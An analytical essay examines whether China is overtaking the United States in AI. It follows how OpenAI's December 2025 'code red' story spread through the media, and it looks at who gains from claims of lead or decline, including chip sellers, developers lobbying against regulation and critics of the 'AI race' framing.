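Many people who think China is winning base that view on something other than its models. Qian sorts their reasons into six perceptions. Three concern inputs to AI (talent, electricity and data), and three concern results (commercial success, the use of open-weight models, and diffusion, or the spread of AI through the economy). She argues that most of the six have little bearing on who has the best models, and that people often mistake a stated ambition or a raw resource for an achievement.

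Most Chinese AI researchers in the United States seem to be staying, despite the common claim that they are going home. Qian cites a study of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, of whom 87 were still at one in 2025. Researchers of Chinese origin make up 35.7 percent of the top AI researchers in the United States. Chinese companies pay about an eighth as much as American ones and can offer fewer chips for experiments.

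The Stanford figures look worse for the United States. The Next Web reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the country has fallen by 89 percent since 2017. Both findings can be true, because the first covers people who had already settled in America and the second covers new arrivals. Qian is probably right that this makes little difference over the next year or two. Over a decade, though, attracting few new researchers will hurt a country even if it keeps the ones it has.

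Electricity gives China less of an advantage in AI than national totals suggest, even apart from its shortage of chips. Industry uses almost two-thirds of China's supply, and China produces less electricity per person than the United States. But cheap power does help Chinese companies run their less efficient chips.

Qian disputes the claim that China's large population and extensive surveillance give its developers an advantage in data. She argues that developers in both countries draw on much the same internet, only about 1.1 percent of which is in Chinese, and that Chinese platforms such as WeChat keep their content closed to outsiders. Developers also depend less on raw text than they used to. She cites an estimate that the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, took 67 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing power in early 2024 and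 will take 7 percent by late 2026. The later stages need specialised data, and China's industry for producing it is young.

China is well behind the United States commercially. According to 80,000 Hours, its six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million monthly users, while ChatGPT has more than twice as many weekly users.

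People cite patents and robots just as often. China accounts for 69.7 percent of the world's AI patent filings, according to The Next Web, and for 54 percent of industrial robot installations in 2024, according to CIW. A count of filings doesn't measure how useful the inventions are, and AI companies keep some of their most valuable methods secret instead of patenting them. Many industrial robots repeat fixed movements and contain little AI, so the robot figures are weak evidence about AI, though they are good evidence of China's strength in manufacturing.

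The use of open-weight models is a better argument. According to a count cited by Sequoia Capital, the share of new open-model adaptations built on Alibaba's Qwen rose from 1 percent in January 2024 to 69 percent in February 2026. Sequoia, an investment firm with an interest in the start-ups that use such models, also believes that most American AI start-ups rely on Chinese models somewhere in their products. If so, Chinese developers already greatly influence what others build, even though their best models are months behind.

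Daniel Remler, of the Center for a New American Security, thinks China's cheap models could matter as much as having the strongest model. His argument appeared in a Bloomberg article, which the Russian news agency Прайм summarised in *Китай обгоняет США в гонке ИИ за счет дешевых моделей, пишет Bloomberg* (2026). The headline means "China is overtaking the US in the AI race through cheap models", but Remler's claim is more cautious. He argues that once companies and governments across the developing world have built their systems around the cheap models China offers, switching will be expensive. The United States could then keep the best technology and still lose influence over much of the world.

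His argument depends on how hard it is to switch models. A business that only sends questions to a model can replace it in an afternoon, but switching is much harder for a ministry that has adapted a model to its own records, trained its staff and bought hardware to run it. The open-weight figures don't show how many users are locked in, because they count adaptations, and most of these may be experiments that nobody depends on.

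According to JPMorganChase's report on the two countries, the United States expects the most capable models to bring a decisive advantage, while China expects more from wide adoption and from building AI into factories and machines. If a seven-month-old model is good enough for most of that work, the country that puts it to use first could gain more than the country that built a better one. The robot figures would then deserve more weight, since a country with many automated factories has more places to use AI. But showing that China had benefited would require evidence of gains in productivity or output, not just counts of patents and robots.

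Qian's scepticism is most convincing on her own question of whether these advantages could put China ahead at the frontier within the next few years. China could still gain more influence abroad than the United States, or benefit more economically at home, while its models remain seven months behind. Electricity could also become important if Huawei or its suppliers solve the chip shortage, because China could then power new data centres more easily than the United States.

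## How does a story of decline form and spread?

A story of decline usually begins with real evidence, such as a rival's test score or a leaked memo. Journalists, investors and former employees then repeat and interpret it, so many articles can be based on a few facts. OpenAI's "code red" of December 2025 is a useful example because enough of the coverage survives to separate new information from repetition.

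### OpenAI's code red

The story began when Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025. In *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, Pichai called it Google's most intelligent model, and the announcement listed top scores on several benchmarks. Companies say such things about most of their models, but this time outsiders agreed. VentureBeat reported that Artificial Analysis gave Gemini 3 Pro 73 points on its Intelligence Index, which moved Google from ninth place to first. This was the best new evidence in the episode. Google's rise looked less sudden on the Arena, where, by Google's account, its previous model had already led for more than six months.

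The next piece of news was a memo in which Altman warned his staff that he expected "temporary economic headwinds" and some "rough vibes" because of Google's progress. The Information discussed it on 21 November in a broadcast, *Sam Altman’s Warning About Google, Musk’s $1B+ Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2025). Later accounts disagree about when he wrote it. The Rundown AI, a newsletter, put it in the previous month, which would mean October, before Gemini 3 came out. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*, wrote on 2 December that he had sent it "last week", which can't be right if The Information was discussing it on 21 November. The date matters because an October memo would show that Altman saw the threat coming, while a late November one would look like a reaction to Gemini 3's good reviews.

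Altman sent the code red memo on Monday, 1 December. He told employees that it was "a critical time for ChatGPT" and that they should make it faster, more reliable and more personal. He also postponed other work, including advertising, shopping agents and health tools. This was new and fairly strong evidence of worry, because OpenAI was delaying income it had counted on. But Altman was mainly worried about ChatGPT as a product. According to Goldman, he also wrote that the following week OpenAI would release a reasoning model that beat Gemini 3 in the company's own tests.

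That week's coverage added very little to this. The Information and the *Wall Street Journal* broke the story. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) confirmed the memo through its own unnamed sources but credited The Information for the list of delayed projects. Eight other articles that week, including Goldman's, relied on The Information, the *Journal* or both. Four of them were the same Associated Press (2025) story, based on the *Journal*'s, which ran in American and Irish outlets, including the Irish Examiner, as *OpenAI CEO declares ‘code red’ to improve ChatGPT amid rising competition*. Another, Slashdot's *OpenAI Declares 'Code Red' As Google Catches Up In AI Race*, quoted The Verge, which cited the two original reports. Three newsrooms had their own access to the story, and they all described the same memo, written by one person.

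The wording grew stronger as the story spread. eWeek's headline, *OpenAI Hits the Panic Button as Sam Altman Declares ‘Code Red’* (2025), described an order to improve a product as panic, although the article relied on the *Journal*'s account of the same memo. Slashdot's headline presented the order as news about the "AI race", a much broader subject than the speed and reliability of ChatGPT. Two weeks later, *Inside OpenAI’s fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025) conflated the two memos and attributed the phrase "rough vibes" to the code red memo. It also quoted an OpenAI employee who described the mood as focused but not panicked.

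### Investors, the company and a former researcher

By the following weekend the story had reached the stock market. Vlastelica (2025), in *OpenAI goes from stock market savior to burden as AI risks mount*, wrote that people no longer saw OpenAI as cutting-edge. A group of shares linked to OpenAI had risen 74 percent in 2025, compared with 146 percent for shares linked to Alphabet, Google's parent company. The Nasdaq 100, an index of large, mostly technology companies, had risen 22 percent, so the shares described as a burden were still far ahead of the market over the year. They were under heavy selling pressure by December, but the annual figure doesn't show this because it combines months of enthusiasm with a few weeks of doubt.

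Vlastelica's article did contain new financial information. The bank HSBC estimated OpenAI's spending plans exceeded its expected revenue by about $207 billion up to 2033. That is a serious problem, but HSBC published the estimate on 24 November, a week before the code red, and it had little to do with whether Gemini 3 was the better model. The investors' remarks about changing sentiment were weaker evidence. Investors read the same headlines as everyone else, so their opinions and the share prices were partly a response to the story they seemed to confirm.

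OpenAI responded publicly within days. On 9 December its chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told a Fortune (2025) conference that a "really exciting series of things" was coming. Two days later the company released GPT-5.2. The release was real evidence because outsiders could test the model. On GDPval, OpenAI's own test of professional tasks, GPT-5.2 equalled or beat human experts 70.9 percent of the time, compared with 53.3 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Later independent scores for the two models were about equal.

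OpenAI must have finished GPT-5.2 before Altman sent the code red memo, because customers had been testing the model for several weeks, as Kahn (2025) noted in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*. Many readers must have assumed that the code red had produced the model, a reading invited by The Star's headline, *OpenAI launches GPT-5.2 after 'code red' push to counter Google's Gemini 3* (2025). Fidji Simo, who ran the company's applications, said that the code red had helped with the release but was not the reason for its timing. Still, the *Journal* reported in late July 2026 that executives had overruled employees who wanted more time to improve the model.

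That month Altman also told CNBC that Gemini 3 had affected OpenAI's figures less than the company had feared, a claim nobody outside the company could check. He then told Kantrowitz (2025), in *Sam Altman on OpenAI's Plan to Win*, that code reds were fairly ordinary. PC Gamer quoted him as expecting to declare one "once maybe twice a year for a long time". He had an obvious interest in playing down the alarm, but Kahn and colleagues listed earlier code reds over DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude, which partly supports him. If OpenAI declares code reds that often, a new one is good evidence that its managers see a threat but weak evidence that the company is in unusual trouble.

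Kahn and colleagues also published the most useful usage data, which came from the web analytics firm SimilarWeb. Visits to ChatGPT's website fell from 6 billion in October to 5.844 billion in November, while visits to Gemini's rose 14.3 percent to 1.351 billion. But October has 31 days and November has 30:

> October: 6.000 billion / 31 ≈ 194 million visits a day
>
> November: 5.844 billion / 30 ≈ 195 million visits a day

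If the October total was close to 6 billion, ChatGPT's daily traffic didn't fall, while Gemini's daily visits grew by about 18 percent. ChatGPT was therefore declining relative to Gemini on this measure, but its apparent absolute decline may have come entirely from the months' different lengths. The article also compared ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users with Gemini's 650 million monthly users. This comparison understates ChatGPT's lead, because many people who use an app once a month don't use it every week.

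Another of the article's sources, an anonymous former OpenAI researcher, predicted that if Google overtook OpenAI in raw performance, it would "basically" kill OpenAI's business of selling access to its models. By the time the prediction was published, OpenAI had already released GPT-5.2.

In January 2026, a better-known former employee, Jerry Tworek, announced that he was leaving OpenAI and gave an interview to the podcast Core Memory. He had worked on the company's first reasoning models. The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled* reported that he blamed OpenAI for making mistakes and moving too slowly. His testimony deserves some weight because he was in a position to know and used his own name, but he was vague about the mistakes and assumed that Google had caught up. He also said that Google had made many good decisions and that most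 users can't tell the best models apart. The headline omitted both remarks, and the second makes the race seem much less important to customers.

### One report in four languages

The *Wall Street Journal*'s later account of how OpenAI fell behind Anthropic spread in a similar way. The Indian newspaper Mint reprinted it in full. Around 1 August 2026, the Greek business site ot.gr and the Chinese portal Phoenix (凤凰网) published their own versions, Phoenix's under the title *领先优势丧失、上市蒙阴影，OpenAI如何被Anthropic反超？* (2026). The Russian technology publisher Open Systems (Открытые системы) followed on 10 August with a short digest, *СМИ* (2026). The table compares them with the original.

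| Point in the *Journal*'s article | ot.gr (Greek) | 凤凰网 (Chinese) | Открытые системы (Russian) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic passed OpenAI in revenue growth and valuation | Changed to revenue and valuation | Kept | Changed to revenue and valuation |
| Large investors worried about OpenAI's spending, according to unnamed people | Left out | Kept, with the sourcing | Kept, without the sourcing |
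| OpenAI missed its target of one billion weekly users but has since reached it | Kept | Kept | Kept only the missed target |
| Altman admitted a poor year and promised a better one | Kept | Kept | Left out |
| OpenAI has recently recovered some ground | Mostly kept | Kept, but not in the headline | Left out |
| Credit to the *Journal* | Once, in the fourth paragraph | In the first sentence | In the text, while the headline credits "the media" |

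The Chinese version is the most faithful. It keeps nearly all of the article, including a favourable comment on OpenAI from Dan Shipper, the head of a media and software company. Its headline, which translates as "Lead lost, listing under a cloud: how did Anthropic overtake OpenAI?", is gloomier than the text, and the *Journal*'s introduction had said that OpenAI was fighting for a comeback. The Chinese version also mistakenly states that OpenAI filed to go public a week after Anthropic went public. The *Journal* wrote that OpenAI filed a week after Anthropic filed, and the Chinese text itself describes Anthropic as still preparing for its listing in the autumn.

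ot.gr kept the recovery but made the decline sound worse, with ChatGPT's growth slowing "considerably" where the *Journal* had written only that it had slowed. The Russian digest changed the story most. Someone who read only that version would learn that OpenAI had missed its user target, but not that it had reached one billion since, or that its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had become an instant success with programmers. The headline, which means "Media: OpenAI is losing the AI race because of the wrong strategy", also makes one newspaper sound like several. The digest does cite the *Financial Times* as well, but for a separate report on investment by the large technology companies, which doesn't corroborate anything about OpenAI.

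Changing "revenue growth" to "revenue" is an error, because a small company can grow faster than a large one and still earn much less. The claim in ot.gr and Открытые системы happened to be true, since Anthropic also had the higher revenue in the second quarter, but the original article didn't support it.

Counting the reprint, this makes four published versions and one independent source. A simple calculation shows how much that matters. Suppose that a report of trouble is three times as likely to appear when a company really is in trouble as when it isn't, and that a reader starts with even odds. One report raises the odds to 3 to 1, or 75 percent. Four newsrooms that had each found out separately would raise them much further:

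> 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 to 1, or about 99 percent

Four versions of the same report leave the odds at 3 to 1. A reader who counts each version as separate evidence will be almost certain when only moderate confidence is justified.

The *Journal*'s article drew on several people with knowledge of private talks and on questions that OpenAI employees had put to an executive. It quoted Altman, Simo and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, by name. These sources made it a strong single report, but retelling it didn't make it any stronger. It could spread without a paid campaign because editors had an interesting story to rewrite.

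### Research on why such stories take hold

Four lines of research help explain why editors and readers favour stories of decline. Only one is about AI, and it concerns caution about the technology, not claims that a company is behind.

*The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) studied 12,924 English-language articles published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. Of these, 8,924 were mainly about AI. The other 4,000 came up in the same search but were mainly about other topics, and served as a comparison group. The researchers had two language models write a one-sentence moral for each article, pick keywords from the moral and classify the tone as negative, neutral or positive.

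North American articles about AI stood out for morals about risk, scepticism, greed and bias. They also had a 33 percent chance of being negative, compared with 13 to 15 percent in the other regions. For the comparison articles on other topics, the figures were 41 percent and 15 to 25 percent. North American news was therefore more negative whether or not it was about AI, and it was somewhat less negative about AI than about other topics.

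Piper and Pearman then measured how much of the difference in caution was associated with this general tone. Cautionary morals were 15.1 percentage points more common in North America than elsewhere, but adjusting for each article's tone reduced the gap by two-thirds, to 5.0 points. This reduction probably overstates how much a general habit of negativity can explain. An article about a real danger is likely to be negative because of the danger, so adjusting for tone also removes some genuine concern about AI. The comparison articles support the conclusion better because they show the same regional difference without having AI as their main subject.

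The study gives only limited support to the idea that negativity produces stories of decline. North American articles used the keyword "competitiveness" less than other articles did, so talk of a race may have been more common elsewhere. Coverage of AI in finance and semiconductors, which is closer to business reporting on OpenAI or Google, was generally positive. Agreement between the two language models on which keywords mattered most was also only moderate. English-language outlets in China may also write differently from Chinese-language outlets with domestic readers.

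Evidence on what readers click comes from ordinary news. In *Negativity drives online news consumption*, Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) analysed 22,743 experiments in which the website Upworthy randomly showed visitors different headlines for the same story. The experiments covered about 105,000 headlines, 370 million views and 5.7 million clicks. In a headline of average length, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3 percent, and positive words lowered it. Because the headlines in each experiment were for the same story, their wording must have caused the difference.

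That effect is reliable but small. Visitors clicked on about 154 of every 10,000 headlines they saw, and one more negative word would raise that to about 158. This gives a website that tests its headlines a reason to prefer "panic" to "memo", but a 2.3 percent increase in clicks can't by itself explain why a story spreads round the world. Upworthy also ran its experiments about ten years before the code red and specialised in emotional stories. The result probably carries over to headlines about AI companies, though nobody has shown that the effect there is the same size.

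Political scientists have studied a closer parallel, news coverage that treats elections as a horse race. In a study of ten large American news organisations during the 2016 presidential campaign, Thomas Patterson of Harvard found that 42 percent of the coverage was about who was winning and how, and 10 percent was about policy. Readers seem to want horse-race coverage. During the 2000 campaign, Shanto Iyengar, Helmut Norpoth and Kyu Hahn gave voters a disc with a large collection of election reports and recorded which ones they opened. Stories about the race and the candidates' strategies were the most popular.

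Patterson also observed that reporters fit candidates into four plots: leading, trailing, gaining ground and losing ground. Coverage of AI companies follows the same pattern, and OpenAI has been through all four since 2024. Reporters describe small changes in a poll as "momentum", and they do the same with a change of a few points on an index. But competition among AI companies, unlike an election, has no end date and no agreed measure of victory, so a reporter can declare a new leader every few weeks and no final result will show who was wrong.

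The fourth line of research, on memory, includes *The illusion of moral decline* (Mastroianni and Gilbert, 2023), which combined surveys totaling more than 12 million responses. People in at least 60 countries believed that others had become less moral, and they had been saying so for at least 70 years. Yet people's ratings of how kind or honest those around them were at the time barely changed from one decade to the next. If morality had been falling throughout, those ratings should have fallen too. Mastroianni and Gilbert suggest that the present looks worse than the past because people pay more attention to bad news about strangers and because bad memories lose their force faster than good ones.

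This explanation fits claims about safety better than claims about market position. Anyone can look up OpenAI's share of users from two years ago, but few people have a record of how careful AI companies used to be, and people may remember them as more careful than they were. The impression that these companies have become less careful could still be correct. Applying the explanation to AI is also an analogy, because Mastroianni and Gilbert asked about ordinary people's morals, not about companies. They compared answers to the same question over many years, and a similar comparison for AI would require the same safety measure in every year.

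### What leaks reveal

None of this research shows that reporters are wrong to write about decline. Some of the most important facts about OpenAI became public only because people leaked them. The *Journal* found that OpenAI gave its employees early access to a new version of its programming tool Codex in early 2025, expecting an instant success, but they used it less than executives had hoped. The company's models then held first place on the ECI for most of the next year and a half, so anyone who followed only that index would have missed the problem. Meanwhile, Anthropic won over programmers and their employers.

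Interviews can also reveal how a company judges itself. In March 2026, one OpenAI employee asked why Anthropic seemed to be setting the direction while OpenAI reacted. Simo, who had been OpenAI's second most prominent executive, said the company had lost its way on "side quests" and fallen behind in both research and products. Because she was an insider, her admission is hard to dismiss as a rival's talking point. Some large investors worried in private about OpenAI's spending, while others hedged by investing in Anthropic. Those investments were informative because the investors had their own money at stake.

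Reporters are also quick to write about recoveries. Bergen and Purnell declared Google "fully awake" a week after Gemini 3 came out, and Axios covered the comebacks of Musk and Zuckerberg within months of their companies' worst results. No one appears to have checked whether such stories are as common as stories of decline, but a comeback is newsworthy because an earlier article announced a fall. The *Journal*'s article on how OpenAI fell behind ended with Shipper saying he would bet on OpenAI winning back some of its standing from Anthropic. His prediction looked right after OpenAI's strong third quarter, but less so in December, when the *Journal* reported that the company's revenue had stopped growing.

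## Who gains from saying that a company or a country is behind?

Nearly everyone who comments publicly on how an AI developer compares with its rivals, or how the United States compares with China, stands to gain if people believe them. Some gain by claiming to lead and others by claiming to be behind, and the same person may make both claims to different audiences. In December 2025, Altman declared a code red to OpenAI's staff and then publicly played down the threat from Google.

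| Speaker | Usual claim | Possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Company about to sell shares | It leads its rivals | A higher share price |
| Investor in a developer | That developer leads | A more valuable stake |
| Chief executive addressing staff | The company is behind | More effort and fewer side projects |
| Former employee | The old employer has lost its way | A good reason for leaving, or backing for a new venture |
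| Chip seller | Export limits will cost America its lead | Sales |
| Defence contractor or official | The country is behind | Contracts or a bigger budget |
| Developer facing new rules | The rules would let China win | Fewer rules |
| Testing organisation | The ranking has changed | Attention and customers |

### Companies, investors and former employees

Anthropic reportedly stressed its lead over OpenAI when it spoke to investors ahead of its share sale. It did have a large lead in revenue, so its self-interest shows more in how it measured revenue than in the claim that it led. Anthropic counts sales through cloud companies as its own revenue and OpenAI doesn't, so an investor who heard only Anthropic's version would have known which company led but somewhat overestimated the margin.

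Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, publishes surveys of which models businesses use. In July 2025 it put Anthropic's share of business use at 32 percent and OpenAI's at 25 percent, based on answers from about 150 technical managers. If each manager counts as one vote, the seven-point gap has a standard error of about six points, so the survey was weak evidence that Anthropic was ahead, but newspapers still reported the ranking. A year later Anthropic's quarterly revenue was well above OpenAI's, which suggests that Menlo had the order right or at least anticipated it.

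Former employees know things that outsiders don't, but their interests vary. Someone who leaves to start a competitor benefits if investors think the old employer is in decline, while someone who still owns shares in the old employer loses money, which makes that person's criticism more credible. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in a widely read 2024 essay that the United States had to build enormous amounts of computing power and electricity supply to stay ahead of China. Soon afterwards he launched a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the fund now manages more than $1.5 billion. Putting money behind his forecast suggests that he believed it, but he also earns more if governments and companies take his advice.

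Testing organisations have a milder version of the same problem. They get headlines for a new leader but not for an unchanged ranking, so they have a reason to announce small changes. Several also depend on money or early access to models from the developers they test.

### Contractors and officials

American worry about losing an AI race to China dates from 2017, when China's government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. The defence industry quickly took up this worry. Alexandr Wang, then the chief executive of the data company Scale AI, told a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. The day after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Wang took out a full-page newspaper advertisement reading "America Must Win the AI War". Stanford HAI found the United States far ahead in private investment, which is hard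 to reconcile with Wang's ratio. But he was speaking to a subcommittee on the armed services and may have meant military spending, and whether his claim holds depends on which kind of spending is counted.

Scale AI won a $249 million deal with the Department of Defense in 2022, and Transformer reports that Palantir, a software company that issued similar warnings, won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The department's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. The warnings may not have led to the contracts or the larger request, because the military would probably have bought more AI anyway as the technology improved.

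OpenAI used the argument before it had a product to sell. In 2017, according to a *New Yorker* report that Transformer cites, Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions in public money to compete. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. One of the officials later concluded the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch".

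### Nvidia and Anthropic on chip exports

Nvidia wants to sell its chips in China, and Anthropic wants the American government to stop such sales. Both say their preferred policy would keep America in the lead. Nvidia has called export controls "misguided" and argued that America "wins" by "sharing our technologies with the world". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it builds powerful AI first.

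Companies that favour opposite policies can give similar estimates of the gap. In November 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the *Financial Times* that "China is going to win the AI race". Later that day Nvidia published a softer statement in which he said China was "nanoseconds behind America". In a January 2025 essay, Amodei judged DeepSeek's latest model to be about as good as American models seven to ten months older. Both men treated China as close behind, but Huang took this to mean that export controls had failed, while Amodei thought it made them more important.

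Both sides accept that America should lead, so which side is right depends on what Chinese developers do when they can't buy American chips. Amodei is right if they train weaker models, but if they soon have good chips of their own, the controls will have created a competitor for Nvidia and gained America little. The evidence so far favours Amodei for the next few years, because China still produces only about a fiftieth as much AI computing power as the United States. Huang's argument is about a longer period, so it can't be tested by looking at current production.

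Each company also has a clear interest in its position. Nvidia loses sales under the controls. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, who would otherwise bid for the chips it has to buy or rent. David Sacks, who was the White House's adviser on AI, sided with Nvidia and defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack". By that definition, America could win even if China had the best model, so the two sides measure leadership differently.

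### China as an argument against regulation

Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over Facebook users' data, that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make America "fall behind Chinese competitors". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) adds that his prepared notes included China as an argument against breaking up Facebook.

Developers used the same argument when the Trump administration asked for advice on its AI Action Plan in early 2025. OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". It mentioned China more than 30 times in its submission and cited the rivalry as a reason to build data centres faster, expand government use of AI and loosen copyright rules on training data. Google asked the federal government to override state laws on the most advanced models. Anthropic, which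 is often more favourable to regulation, asked officials to remove barriers to rapid deployment and warned that an energy shortage could push American developers overseas.

Claims to be ahead can serve the same purpose. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that in September 2026, when Trump rejected calls for new limits on AI, he insisted that "we are leading China, and all others". A politician can oppose a rule because the country is behind and needs to catch up, or because it is ahead and shouldn't risk its lead. If both arguments lead to the same policy, the policy doesn't depend on the size of the gap.

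In 2024, a California bill, SB 1047, would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before release. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website where residents could read that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The governor vetoed the bill, though his main stated objection was that it singled out models by their size and cost instead of how people used them. In 2025 the American Edge Project, a group that Meta funds, ran television and Facebook advertisements about an AI race with China. Its chief executive has separately argued that a "patchwork" of state laws would help China get ahead.

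That August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund called Leading the Future, which raised more than $100 million. In May 2026, *Wired* reported on a campaign by Build American AI, a group tied to the fund, that offered influencers $5,000 a video to present Chinese AI as a threat. The fund says it aims to support candidates "aligned with the pro-AI agenda" and to oppose policies that help China gain superiority in AI, so the videos' message matched its public position. But a viewer who doesn't know about the payment will take a video for the influencer's own opinion, and several such videos may look like independent agreement even though one campaign paid for them all. The method is also cheap, since a hundred videos would cost $500,000, or about half a percent of what the fund had raised.

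Industry also has an advantage in less public settings. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied six Senate hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. The participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry, and they described alternatives to their own proposals as anything from infeasible to anti-American. Six hearings of one subcommittee are a small sample, and people who build AI are obvious witnesses for a hearing about it. But senators who hear mostly from companies will have trouble distinguishing the companies' expertise from their interests.

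Warning that a country will fall behind doesn't always get a policy passed. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that included a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Supporters of the ban said America would lose to China without it. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

### "Mutually Assured Deregulation"

Abiri calls the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race "Regulation Sacrifice". Without disputing that there is a race, he asks whether deregulation would make a country more secure. It would do so only if speed produced a lasting lead, if regulation slowed developers considerably, and if the lead were worth more to national security than the safeguards. Abiri rejects all three assumptions.

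On the first point, Abiri argues that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from nine percent to two in thirteen months. Those percentages come from Arena ratings, so they are a poor measure of the gap's size. Measured in time, the American lead has held at roughly six to eight months. That is still a short time to benefit from having no rules, and a Chinese developer that reaches the same level half a year later can misuse the same abilities. Abiri's argument depends on leads being short, so the correction does not undermine it.

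Abiri's evidence on the second assumption comes largely from environmental law. Reviews of that research find that regulation generally has small effects on competitiveness and sometimes encourages cleaner technology. He also credits environmental standards with creating the electric-car makers Tesla and BYD, which is a stronger claim than the research supports. The comparison with AI is limited because a car maker that spends a year meeting an emissions standard usually still has a market, while an AI developer that is a year late may have lost its customers to a newer model.

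How much regulation would reduce an American lead depends on the rule. If a compulsory test delayed every American release by one month while Chinese developers continued at full speed, a seven-month lead would shrink by about a seventh. The actual loss would probably be smaller, because Chinese developers learn from American models and would have to wait longer for the next one. A rule that delayed releases by a year could erase the lead. Both rules count as "regulation", but people on each side tend to argue as if the word meant only the kind that supports their case.

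The third part of Abiri's case is about security. In the near term, he expects deregulation to make cyberattacks and mass disinformation easier. Later, unsupervised models could help small groups make biological weapons, and eventually competing countries might deploy systems they can't control. A country that removes its safeguards is itself exposed to each of these dangers. If its rival does the same, both become less safe and neither gains a lasting advantage, which is why his title plays on the Cold War doctrine of mutually assured destruction.

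This is the best part of the argument, but it doesn't cover every case. Safeguards on American models don't stop an attacker who uses a Chinese one, and someone who expects China to deploy dangerous systems whatever America does could still prefer that America have them first. Abiri would have to reply that an American lead gives little protection against such systems. That may well be true of biological weapons, but it is less clear for cyberattacks, where the more capable model can also find and repair weaknesses before an attacker finds them.

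### "The Most Dangerous Fiction"

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, disputes that China is racing America to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. In "The Most Dangerous Fiction", first circulated in May 2025, he concludes that this story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", as Rendall and colleagues quote him. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a longer passage in which he argues that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, and that the stronger versions of this story are promoted almost exclusively in the West. He adds that many of the promoters benefit through their investments or through looser regulation, and that the race to AGI that does exist is mainly between American companies.

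Much of the evidence about China comes from Transformer's article, whose author has written a paper with Ó hÉigeartaigh. China's main AI strategy, AI+, aims to spread AI through the economy and doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan of March 2026 mentions general AI only as something to explore. The government also hasn't gathered the country's computing power in one place, which a state project to build AGI would probably require. Zhipu, one of the Chinese companies that say they want AGI, has raised around $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI.

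Rendall and colleagues agree that China does not obviously behave, at least in public, as if it were racing to superintelligence. They point out that America's behaviour doesn't fit such a race either, because a government convinced it was in one would hardly let Nvidia sell China its powerful H200 chips. They write that some people who promote the story of a race probably believe it, and that others may be inflating the threat on purpose. They compare the technology industry's lobbying to earlier cases in which groups with privileged information and a stake in competitive policies exaggerated foreign dangers.

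AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the idea of an arms race "a critical asset for US AI firms" because it brings them government support. But *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) reviewed the academic and policy literature and found that state actors and policy commentators largely drive the framing, because they see AI's military uses as vital to national security. The evidence fits a mixture of these two explanations. The Biden administration restricted chip exports in October 2022 partly because some of its advisers expected AGI to bring lasting dominance, and the restrictions cost Nvidia sales. A story that existed only to serve the technology industry would not have led to that policy. However, several of Trump's AI officials came from the companies and investment firms that gain from the story, so it isn't always possible to separate the government's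 view from the industry's.

### The case that the rivalry is real

Chinese leaders have described AI as a contest. In 2018, Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's leadership that China should occupy "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies". In April 2025 he called AI a strategic technology and urged officials to master advanced chips. Wen Gao, a prominent computer scientist, wrote in the party newspaper that AI was the "strategic commanding height for competition among major powers". Abiri, who collected these statements, also reports that in 2023 China dropped a general licensing requirement from its draft rules on generative AI. He thinks China sacrificed regulation much as the United States did, though it kept its security assessments and strict controls on content.

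Both governments also act like rivals. Zhang (2026) describes Washington and Beijing as competing to control the next generation of AI and "laying down markers" before a summit of their leaders. The United States had just tightened its rules on electronics-testing laboratories in mainland China and Hong Kong, and Beijing had protested.

OpenAI's warning about 2030 is self-serving, but it has a factual basis, because China's 2017 plan sets that year as the target for becoming a world leader in AI. China presumably wants to overtake the current leader.

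None of this shows that China is racing to superintelligence, the claim Ó hÉigeartaigh rejects most firmly. A government can want the best factories, weapons and chips without believing that one invention will bring permanent dominance. His case against a race to superintelligence is persuasive, but his case against a rivalry in general is weaker, and the word "fiction" is likely to make readers reject both ideas. Even on superintelligence the evidence is thin, because the absence of AGI from a published plan reveals little about what China's leaders discuss in private.

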